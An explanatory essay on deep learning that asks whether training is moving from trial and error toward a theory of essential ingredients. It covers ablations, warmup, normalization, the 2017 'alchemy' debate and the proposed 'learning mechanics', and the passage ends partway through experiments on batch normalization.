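# Is neural network training moving from trial and error toward a theory of which ingredients are essential?

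## What goes into training a neural network, and what "essential" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A computer trains the network by running it on example data, measuring how wrong the output is, and shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with fresh examples, often more than a million times. Image classifiers, translation systems and the language models behind chatbots are all trained this way.

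The loop is simple, but large networks rarely train well on the loop alone. Engineers add other ingredients, such as particular kinds of layers, rules and schedules for how far to move the weights, and ways of picking the starting values. An ingredient is any part that one could remove or replace. Engineers found most of them by trying things and keeping what worked, which some researchers have likened to alchemy. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree about the trial and error but expect a theory to replace it. Such a theory would have to explain which ingredients a network needs, and why.

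### One training step

Most current language models are transformers. Take a small one that learns to predict the next word of a text.

A program draws a *batch* of text passages and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, a list of numbers, in a table that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The length of these vectors is the *width* of the network.

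The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the *depth*. Each layer holds two blocks. The *attention* block moves information between positions in the text. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares each query with the keys of the tokens so far, and mixes the values of the tokens that match best:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

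Here $d$ is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one.

The *feed-forward* block treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies an *activation function*, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The block needs some activation function between the two matrices because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single one, so the second matrix would otherwise add nothing that the first could not do.

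Around each block runs a *skip connection*, which adds the block's input to its output, so that the next block receives $x+f(x)$. The part that computes $f$ is the *branch*. *Normalization* rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Transformers mostly use layer normalization or a close relative. Layer normalization takes a vector $v$, subtracts its mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift:

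$$\text{LayerNorm}(v)=\gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The original transformer normalizes after adding the skip connection (Post-LN). Many later transformers instead normalize the input of the branch (Pre-LN). Image networks often use *batch normalization*, which computes the mean and standard deviation across the examples in a batch.

After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

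The program then works backward from the loss through all the layers with the chain rule of calculus. This yields the *gradient*: for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The update moves each weight the other way:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.498. This method is gradient descent, the simplest *optimizer*, or rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Practitioners mostly prefer more complex optimizers such as Adam, its variant AdamW, and Muon, which modify the gradient before applying it.

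Training repeats the same step on one batch of data after another. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the whole training procedure for a small language model into one Python file that needs no outside libraries. A comment at the top of the file reads "Everything else is just efficiency."

### The settings

Researchers must choose many numbers, called *hyperparameters*, before training begins. *DepthBench* (2026) uses a fairly typical set in its experiments on skip connections. *Initialization* sets the starting weights, here by drawing them at random from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The *batch size*, the amount of data used for each update, is about a million tokens. The learning rate rises in a straight line to its peak during *warmup*, the first 10% of the steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak during *decay*. *Weight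 decay*, with a coefficient of 0.1, pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update. The experimenters searched for the best peak learning rate, trying four values between 0.0005 and 0.005 for most architectures.

Large models have much the same list of ingredients, with larger numbers. The 7-billion-weight language model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has a width of 4,096. Its main training stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or roughly 1.4 million updates. The *compute* for that stage, meaning the total amount of arithmetic, was about 2.5 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Nobody repeats a run of that size to see what one ingredient does, so most of the evidence about ingredients comes from much smaller networks.

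### Taking an ingredient out

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or reverts one ingredient and measures what changes. The computer scientist Allen Newell borrowed the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Model builders now also use it for experiments that swap one ingredient for another, and they run ablations often. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* has a chapter titled "Every Big Model Starts with a Small Ablation". *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, tested each major design choice separately against a well-tuned baseline, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text.

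Ablations are hard to interpret because the experimenter usually tuned the remaining settings with the missing part in place. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), removing the normalization of queries and keys made training diverge (the loss rose sharply instead of falling). The paper rightly limits this finding to the learning rate tuned for the intact network, since a lower rate might have prevented the divergence. The best learning rates for the two architectures it compared also differed by a factor of two, so using the same rate for both would have favored one of them.

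Other parts of the training recipe can also undo a change. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) multiplied a signal inside the network by a constant, and the network appeared to recover convincingly from the damage of an ablation. But the optimizer, AdamW, had absorbed the constant within about 200 steps, so the paper dropped that interpretation and changed the starting weights instead.

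### Essential for what?

Suppose the ablation is clean and the network does get worse. Warmup is a useful example here because people have called it essential for several different reasons.

Sometimes a network fails to train without learning-rate warmup. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a small Post-LN transformer to translate German into English and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The model reached about 34 with 4,000 steps of warmup but only 8.45 without warmup, which is useless as translation. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

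A different claim is that warmup gives the best result for the compute spent. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, compared the shortest warmup that let training succeed with the one that gave the lowest loss, in language models of up to 350 million weights. The first was often far shorter. Their best runs spent between 30,000 and 50,000 of 128,000 steps warming up. With warmup held near 1,000 steps, the loss was about 0.014 higher on average than with the best duration they tested at each learning rate. Someone who checks only whether training succeeds would therefore find a short warmup sufficient and miss the gain from a longer one.

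Some ingredients are needed only because of another choice in the recipe. When Xiong and colleagues moved the normalization to the Pre-LN position, the same translation model reached about 34 with no warmup. *GradInit* (2021) kept the Post-LN design but chose the starting weights more carefully, and also trained without warmup. The need for warmup also depends on the peak learning rate. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), a language model with 70 million weights converged at a peak rate of 0.01 with warmup and did much worse at that rate without it. At the lower rates that Topollai and Choromanska tested, little or no warmup could be enough.

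All these variations still seem to need something that keeps the first updates from destabilizing training. Warmup does this, but so does moving the normalization or using a better initialization. It helps to distinguish an ingredient from its purpose, because a recipe can drop any particular ingredient as long as something else serves the same purpose. Similarly, the algebra above shows that the feed-forward block needs some nonlinearity, but it gives no reason to prefer ReLU.

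Whether an ingredient is essential also depends on which result one measures. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) calls warmup essential for tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a large one. With warmup over 1–5% of training, the results were too noisy to extrapolate, and at 10% they were much more consistent. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that seemingly minor architectural choices affect how well a language model can later extend to long texts. "Essential" therefore means needed for a stated result, given the rest of the recipe, the size of the model and the budget.

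### Two ingredients, one function

Ingredients that can stand in for each other set a trap for anyone who relies on ablations. Imagine a recipe that contains both A and B, where either one is enough:

| | With B | Without B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With A | trains | trains |
| Without A | trains | fails |

Suppose two ingredients, A and B, can each substitute for the other. Removing either one from the full recipe does no harm, but removing both stops training altogether. An experimenter who removes only one at a time could wrongly conclude from two sound experiments that neither matters. Starting from a recipe that includes A but not B can lead to the opposite mistake, because removing A then stops training and A looks indispensable, even though B would have worked as well.

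De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found a real case of this in image networks with skip connections. Ingredient A is batch normalization. Ingredient B is a multiplier at the end of each branch, which starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of blocks, so that the branches begin small. The test accuracies, in percent, are for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes:

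| Layers | Batch normalization | Scaled-down branches | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 94.7 | 94.2 | failed |
| 1000 | 94.6 | 94.2 | failed |

"Failed" means that accuracy never moved from its starting level at any learning rate De and Smith tried, across a 4,096-fold range. In their account, batch normalization shrinks each branch relative to the skip connection at the start of training, so every block initially passes its input through almost unchanged. The multiplier has the same effect directly.

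They tested this by moving batch normalization onto the skip path, where it does not shrink the branch. If the shrinking is what counts, batch normalization should not help there, and very deep networks once again failed to train. I find this more convincing than the ablation alone because it separates the ingredient from its function.

The same reasoning explains a disagreement about Fixup, an earlier method for training such networks without normalization. Fixup makes four changes, and its inventors considered one of them, smaller starting weights in the branches, essential. De and Smith found this change unnecessary when they set the last layer of each branch to zero at the start, which is another of the four. Either change alone was enough in the networks they tested, because each makes the branches small.

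### How depth and batch size change the table

At 16 layers, the network trains even with neither ingredient, and scores half a percentage point lower than with batch normalization. Someone who worked only with networks of that depth would have no reason to think the function mattered much.

The comparison also depends on batch size. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, De and Smith trained a 50-layer network with batches of 256 images and got 75.0% accuracy with batch normalization and 74.9% with the multiplier (plus some added bias terms). With batches of 4,096, the figures were 74.9% and 70.8%. Batch normalization also allows a higher learning rate before training becomes unstable, and large batches need that higher rate. The multiplier replaces one function of batch normalization but only part of the other, and the difference would not be noticeable with small batches.

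Transformers behave similarly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, trained English–German translation models of increasing depth. Post-LN reached a BLEU score of 27.80 with 6 layers each in the encoder and decoder, but failed to train with 12 or 18. Lengthening the warmup from 8,000 updates to as many as 32,000 did not fix the 18-layer model. Pre-LN trained at all three depths. So warmup is a good enough substitute for moving the normalization only when the transformer is shallow.

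The learning rate matters even in the shallow case. Liu and colleagues also removed warmup from a 6-layer model and tried 15 combinations of optimizer settings. Post-LN diverged with 7 of them and trained with the other 8, beating Pre-LN in 7 of those 8. So "Post-LN needs warmup" is a fair summary for the settings Xiong and colleagues tested, but it is too strong as a general rule.

Gains overlap, as failures do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute each of several improvements saved on its own. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the improvements together produced a 7.9-fold reduction.

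### Why seeing everything has not been enough

Neural network training is hard to understand even though researchers can measure it in detail. Simon and colleagues list what makes up a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task, and the learning rule with its starting weights and settings. Researchers have full access to all of these. They can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, and they can rerun the experiment with one thing changed. Physicists often have to infer the equation of motion from observations, but researchers already know the rule that updates a network's weights. The paper attributes the difficulty to complexity. Each weight's update depends on the other weights, the relationships are nonlinear, the settings interact, and no one has a simple description of what is in the data.

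*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that researchers know an artificial network's connections, dynamics and whole training history, yet a meaningful understanding "still eludes us". Lillicrap and Kording (2019) offer a reason in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but no known short list of rules is enough to play Go well. A trained network likewise holds a lot of detailed knowledge about the world, most of which can't be compressed into anything a person could read, although the code that trains it may be less than 100 lines long. They therefore advise studying learning rules and architectures, which people can write down and explain to each other.

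That is encouraging for anyone who wants a theory of the recipe, since the recipe is the short part. But I think Lillicrap and Kording make it sound easier than it is when they say that practitioners "undeniably understand these lines of code". Practitioners know what each line computes, but it can take years to work out why the line has to be there. Batch normalization, for example, is a subtraction, a division and a learned rescaling. It came into use in 2015, and De and Smith's account of how it makes very deep networks trainable dates from 2020.

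Exhaustive testing can't solve this problem either. A recipe with 20 ingredients, each present or absent, has 2²⁰ versions, a little over a million, and the results at one depth and batch size may not hold at another. Experimenters can test only a few of these combinations. To draw conclusions about the rest, they need to know which functions training requires and which ingredients perform them.

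## The charge of alchemy, the case for a theory, and how to judge between them

In December 2017, researchers quarreled publicly over this lack of understanding. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the "test of time" award for an older paper at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, because people in the field kept collecting tricks that worked well but that nobody could explain.

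Rahimi did not mean the comparison to alchemy purely as an insult, since alchemists discovered many useful things. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases, he says in a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. He could accept alchemy in a photo-sharing service, but he objected to it in a technology that had become important to society.

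### What Rahimi and Recht complained of

A good part of the speech dealt with how fragile gradient descent can be. In one example, training broke after a change in the way the software rounded numbers. Rahimi and Recht took this example back a week later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), because a colleague had found the cause. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient,

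$$v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

where $\beta_2$ is normally 0.999. The average starts at zero, and Adam corrects for that by dividing $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so the average never left zero and the correction divided by zero. This was a software bug, and it showed nothing about gradient descent itself.

Two other examples held up better, both from the public list of problems that users had reported with TensorFlow, a software library for training networks. Changing the order in which a computer adds numbers should affect only the rounding in the last digits, but it led gradient descent to very different regions of the space of weights. Rahimi also showed a two-layer network on which gradient descent did not settle into a minimum. A second colleague objected that the problem was unrealistic because its condition number, the ratio between the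 most and the least that a matrix stretches a vector, was 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht reran it at 10⁵ and saw similar behavior. The example was small enough for an outsider to find the weak spot and for the speakers to check it within a week, which is much of what they wanted from experiments.

Rahimi also criticized batch normalization, complaining that nobody understood it. He was nervous and skipped a sentence praising how well it works, so the passage sounded more dismissive than he intended, but he and Recht stood by the complaint.

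*An Addendum to Alchemy* also argues that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can fit it, so the architectures that survive are the ones that suit those optimizers. A new optimizer may then lower the training error faster but do worse on fresh data, and this result doesn't show whether the optimizer is poor or people had picked the architecture to suit the old one. Ablations have the same problem, because people adjust the rest of a recipe to suit each part.

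They proposed more "rigor," by which they meant controlled experiments of the kind physicists run. They cared about this more than about additional mathematics. They wanted people to put more work into justifying their inventions, without inventing less, and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues made more concrete recommendations in a talk and paper at another conference, in Vancouver. According to Live Science, they recommended deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, and running basic sanity tests on the results.

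### LeCun's reply

The best-known answer came from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He found the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built a thing before anybody had a theory of it. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. This happens, he said, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

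LeCun also thought the speech was dangerous. Gradient descent was not guaranteed to find a good solution when training neural networks, although in practice it did. He said the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years for lack of this guarantee and turned to methods with better theorems. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

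The reply is a strong argument against giving up a working method until a proof arrives, but Rahimi and Recht had not suggested doing that. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching. He argued that experts build good intuitions from huge numbers of experiments but talk about entire models at once, so a newcomer sees only magic. He wanted experts to pass on what they knew as simple experiments and theorems about small building blocks.

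*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, grants LeCun's point for people with a practical goal. For people who want to understand, it recommends starting under the street light, with the simplest case, and working outward. Its writer teaches cryptography and also compares that field's early period, before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy, though cryptography eventually got its theory.

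### What steam engines and airplanes show

In LeCun's two most famous cases, the invention did come before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was at work in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and a usable mathematical theory of wings followed over the next fifteen years or so. The absence of a theory of neural network training in 2017, or now, therefore doesn't show that none will come.

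The later examples on the list are less clear-cut. Radio did precede information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had worked out electromagnetic waves on paper in the 1860s, about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The list also includes only successes, and alchemy belongs in the same history. Chemistry kept some of the alchemists' techniques but showed that their methods could not achieve their main goal. A theory of training could likewise show that some current ingredients do nothing useful.

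The inventors relied on simple experiments on small building blocks, not blind trial, even before the theory existed, which supports Rahimi on this point. LeCun wrote that criticizing machine learning for lacking theory was like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot. But Watt began with a small model of a Newcomen engine, measured where the steam went, and found that most of it was reheating a cylinder that cold water had just chilled. This led him to the separate condenser. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and measured small model wings.

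Carnot's result also shows what a theory can add to a working recipe. In modern notation, no engine running between a hot temperature $T_h$ and a cold one $T_c$, measured from absolute zero, can turn more than a fraction

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of its heat into work. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C that is about 21%. The fluid does not appear in the formula. Engineers could read off that an engine needs a temperature difference, that steam is replaceable, and how much room for improvement remained. Nobody has a result of that kind for a whole training recipe.

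The analogy may mislead about how directly a designer controls the product. In an interview that Imbue, an AI company, published with the 2026 paper on learning mechanics, Daniel Kunin pointed out that bridge engineers design the bridge itself, while people who train networks design a process that produces the network. A theory therefore has to follow the effect of each choice through all of training.

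### The case for learning mechanics

Kunin wrote that paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, with Jamie Simon and twelve others. It too uses the steam engine and the airplane, as reasons to look for the theory now. Thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft and a better understanding of birds.

Their thesis is that a theory has begun to appear, and that it will describe the important statistics of training, of a network's internal representations and final weights, and of its performance. They call it *learning mechanics*. Mechanics in physics studies how forces move objects through space, and training moves a network through the space of its possible weights, with gradients in the role of forces. The theory would deal with averages and totals, much as the physics of gases deals with pressure and leaves individual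 molecules alone. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as networks without activation functions.
- Mathematical limits, such as infinite width, make networks easier to analyze and still bring out behavior that real ones share.
- Simple formulas describe some overall measurements, including how the loss falls as models grow.
- Theorists can work out how certain hyperparameters affect training and how to adjust them with network size, which leaves a simpler system to study.
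- Networks with different architectures and training data often end up behaving alike, which hints at a common cause.

In the Imbue interview, Simon recalls that the group drew up the list during a week in a cabin, at first as advice for people entering the field to look for toy models, take limits and study their hyperparameters. They later noticed that each piece of advice had led to some successes, and recast the list as evidence. The list therefore shows that these methods have been productive, but it is weaker support for the claim that the results will combine into one theory. Simon and colleagues themselves say that the solvable nonlinear models each capture only part of the behavior and lack a common framework.

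They also set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the rule that updates the weights and eventually deriving any assumptions it borrows. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough to be checked with simple, repeatable measurements. It should be comprehensive, covering training, representations and weights together without describing every detail. It should be intuitive, favoring simple insight over technical difficulty. It should be useful, greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning, helping people design datasets, and giving safety work a firmer basis. Finally, it should be humble, meaning clear about where it applies. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

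Some of these criteria, such as whether a result is intuitive or fundamental, are matters of taste. Outsiders can more easily check whether a theory is predictive, useful and humble, because its predictions can fail, builders can go on tuning networks as before, and a network can depart from the theory within the range where the theory should hold.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning, and that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". They agree with Rahimi about the state of the field, nine years later, but they disagree with people who think it will stay that way.

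### Decades without success

Researchers have worked on the theory of neural networks for decades, and a skeptic may reasonably expect further work to go no better. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the field's worst setback.

Until about 2016, theorists mostly wanted to explain why networks do well on examples they have not seen. Their main tool was a bound of the form

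$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\text{penalty}$$

where the penalty grows with the richness of the set of functions that the network can represent and shrinks as the number of examples rises. By the standard measures, even a network with 100,000 weights was so rich that the bound promised nothing. Theorists hoped to find a better measure, under which the networks that training actually reaches would count as simple.

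Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorized the labels. One reached 95.2% accuracy on its ImageNet training pictures, and standard techniques for discouraging memorization did little to prevent this. On a ten-class problem with random labels, training error is near zero and test error has to be about 90%, so the penalty in the bound must be at least 90 percentage points. Any penalty that depends only on the architecture and training method, and not on the data, is just as large when the labels are correct. The bound then allows a test error of 90% for a network that in fact does very well.

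Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that experiments are now cheap and fast, that people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the effort, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These points are fair, but they would be equally true if the project were going to fail. A better answer is that the goal has changed. Earlier theorists sought guarantees that hold for every function a network could represent, while researchers in learning mechanics aim to predict accurately what typically happens. The random-label experiment does not count against such predictions.

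In the discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the essayist complains that learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far that it is uninteresting. The essayist compares the field with physicists' understanding of the sun before the Second World War. Those physicists could not predict everything about the sun, but they knew what it was made of and how it produced its energy. In the essayist's view, deep learning theory in 2026 has some statistical regularities and some rough limiting cases, but hardly anything comparable to that knowledge. A commenter replies that a theory explains only tiny fractions of what people observe until enough of its pieces are in place. After reading more of the work that Simon and colleagues cite, the essayist became slightly more positive, mainly about one line of research on very wide networks.

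### From toy models to language models

The systems that theorists can solve are primitive compared with a large language model. Matus Telgarsky, a theorist at New York University who has proved results about depth, writes in his slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* that the current theory of depth in plain feed-forward networks "provides no practical guidance". Theorists have some understanding of what a third layer adds to two, but he sees none beyond that, and he lists his own work among the impractical results.

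Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of language models will take a long time, but in the meantime they point to "local theories", which explain one piece of the system and can be useful without an account of the whole. Their examples are rules for scaling hyperparameters and optimizers that came out of theoretical work.

A local theory could answer much of the question of which ingredients are essential. Explaining why a 100-layer network fails without small branches doesn't require explaining how a language model writes a sonnet. But ingredients interact. A theory of warmup alone would have to include every setting that changes whether a network needs warmup, and each one makes the theory less local. De and Smith's explanation of batch normalization handles this by identifying a quantity that several ingredients affect, the size of the branch relative to the skip connection.

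### Whether the answer lies in the data

Another objection is that a theory may need to explain the structure of text and images rather than the recipe, since very different architectures learn the same tasks about equally well. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of their paper on the Alignment Forum, sharpens the objection by arguing that theorists now have sophisticated tools for studying the learning process but have had great trouble connecting them to the best models, so the complexity that matters is probably in the data. The reviewer replies that deep learning theory already had sophisticated tools in 2016, and their failure then showed only that they were the wrong tools. What a network learns also depends on the network, since a rock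 exposed to the same data learns nothing. The reviewer also asks why a theory of data should do better if theories of learning have been useless in practice.

The objection has more force for some results than for others. De and Smith's explanation of why very deep networks fail at the start of training includes almost nothing about the pictures. But explaining why one recipe reaches a loss 0.01 lower than another on ordinary text, or predicting how fast the loss falls as the model grows, may well require knowing something about text.

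### Has the theory helped anyone yet?

The reviewer's main complaint in *Quick Paper Review* is that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained facts that people already knew. The reviewer makes an exception for rules for carrying hyperparameters from small networks to large ones, the best known of which is μP (Maximal Update Parameterization), but says that one could find even these by experiment or derive them from a simple toy model. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that the academic theories have not been useful in practice for language models.

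In the Imbue interview, by contrast, Simon says that large laboratories have teams working on how every hyperparameter should scale with every other. He says that μP "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and that its ideas are now part of how people think about making models bigger.

Neither side documents its claim. The reviewer reports private conversations with unnamed engineers. Simon has a stake in the answer, and Imbue, which employs him as a research fellow, funds the work. Simon and the reviewer also mean different things by theory. Simon asks his interviewers to use a broader definition, under which an exponent measured from a plot is already an early form of theory, one that theorists can often explain later. The reviewer means the mathematics in academic papers. Both could be right if laboratories measure their own scaling rules but seldom read the proofs.

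The simplicity of the rules' derivation is a weak objection, because Simon and colleagues want simple derivations and a harder one would be no more useful to builders. A stronger objection is that experiment could have found the rules anyway, so the theory may only have saved people some work. Settling this would require knowing what builders did before and after they had the theory, and how much tuning it spared them.

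### Five tests of understanding

Both sides want evidence but seldom say what evidence would change their minds. Their demands suggest five tests for any proposed explanation of an ingredient. For each test, a weaker result could be mistaken for a pass.

| Test | What the theory has to do | What does not count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Say in advance which ingredients can go and what must replace them | Running every ablation and reporting the results |
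| Prediction | Give a number before the run | Choosing the formula after seeing the number |
| Failure | Say which networks will not train | Naming only networks that everyone already avoids |
| Design | Yield an ingredient that beats well-tuned rivals | Trying hundreds of ideas and publishing the winner |
| Use | Lead builders to rely on it and tune less | A rule of thumb that spread because it was convenient |

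The removal test follows what Rahimi and his colleagues asked for in 2018, but adds that the theory must name substitutes, since ingredients can stand in for each other. Failure and design both appear in an open question from Simon and colleagues, who hope for principles that explain why modern optimizers succeed, predict when they will fail, and help people invent better ones. Telgarsky also lists designing new algorithms as one of the roles theory could take. Another is analyzing existing methods, and he advises theorists who choose it to accept being left behind. The use test comes from the dispute over whether theory has helped anyone, and from the stated aim of reducing hyperparameter tuning.

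An explanation can be right about why an ingredient is needed without producing a better one, so it can do well on some of the tests and less well on others. De and Smith's account of batch normalization is an example. It does well on removal, because the multiplier it proposes as a replacement works, and on failure, because very deep networks with neither ingredient did not train. It does less well on design, because the multiplier performed slightly worse than batch normalization and fell well behind it with large batches.

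The use test needs the most care. Builders may rely on a rule nobody understands, as they did with batch normalization, or ignore a correct theory because their own measurements are good enough. Widespread use is good evidence that a theory saves work, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

### Why prediction counts for more

The complaint that theorists mostly explain known facts matters because known facts are easy to explain. Someone who has seen the result can adjust the assumptions until they lead to it, and several different sets of assumptions usually work.

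Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. On seeing a result, one should multiply the odds that a theory is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{theory right})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{theory wrong})}$$

Suppose the loss of a language model falls as a power of its size, and the exponent is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. One theorist predicts before the measurement that it will be 0.10, give or take 0.01. A wrong theory would hit that range only 4% of the time, so a hit multiplies the odds that the theory is right by about 25. Another theorist waits for the measurement and then sets a free constant so that the formula gives 0.10. The formula could have been made to match any other value just as well, so the match leaves the odds unchanged.

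Learning mechanics has yet to pass this test. Simon and colleagues call predicting these exponents from first principles a decisive test for any theory of scaling, and say that no existing framework can do it reliably in realistic settings.

Whether a theory could have been adjusted to fit a result matters more than whether it predicted the result in advance. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. When Albert Einstein derived the discrepancy in 1915, it still counted heavily for general relativity, because his equations had no constant he could adjust to get the right figure. An explanation of an old fact about neural networks deserves credit on the same terms, so a reader should check how many constants and assumptions the theorist was free to choose. A prediction made in advance is easier to trust mainly because the reader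 can skip that check.

Prediction alone isn't enough either. Builders can fit a curve to the losses of small models and often predict the loss of a larger one well, yet Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Builders also can't tell from the curve which parts of the training recipe the predicted loss depends on, or whether the prediction would still hold with a different optimizer.

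## Experiments that take normalization out

For years after 2015, most people who trained deep networks treated normalization as indispensable. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that new architectures often replace attention or convolution but almost always keep the normalization layers. There are practical reasons to remove these layers, because each has to collect statistics before it can output anything, which takes time and, when a model runs across several chips, requires communication between them. Researchers have removed normalization in many ways, so it is a good ingredient for the removal test.

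### The three formulas

All three common kinds subtract or divide by statistics of the numbers passing through the network, and differ in which numbers they use. Batch normalization treats each feature (each position in the vector) separately and compares it across the $N$ examples in the batch:

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{ik},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{ik}-\mu_k)^2,\qquad \text{BatchNorm}(x_{ik})=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k$$

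LayerNorm does the same arithmetic within a single token's vector. RMSNorm, which most recent language models use, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the vector's $d$ numbers:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(v)=\gamma\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}v_k^2}}$$

In practice all three add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.

If we ignore the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns a token's vector (1, 1, 7, 7) into (−1, −1, 1, 1), because the vector's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 3. RMSNorm turns the same vector into (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4), because its root mean square is 5. Multiplying the vector by 10 would change neither output, since both layers discard its overall size.

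With batch normalization, the result for one example depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch has two examples, and the first has a 1 in some position. If the second has a 5 there, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2, and the 1 becomes −1. If the second has a −3 there instead, the 1 becomes +1.

### The first explanation and its refutation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. When training changes the weights of an early layer, it also changes the distribution of inputs to later layers, which then have to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in distribution *internal covariate shift* and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) describes this as the most widespread explanation, but Lipton and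 Steinhardt objected that nobody had rigorously shown that the speedup comes from reducing the shift.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the 2015 explanation by reintroducing the shift in layer inputs that batch normalization was supposed to reduce. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every step, so each layer's input distribution kept changing too. If the explanation were right, the noise should have cancelled most of batch normalization's benefit. The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one, and much better than a network without normalization, even though its distributions were less stable than those in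 the unnormalized network. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

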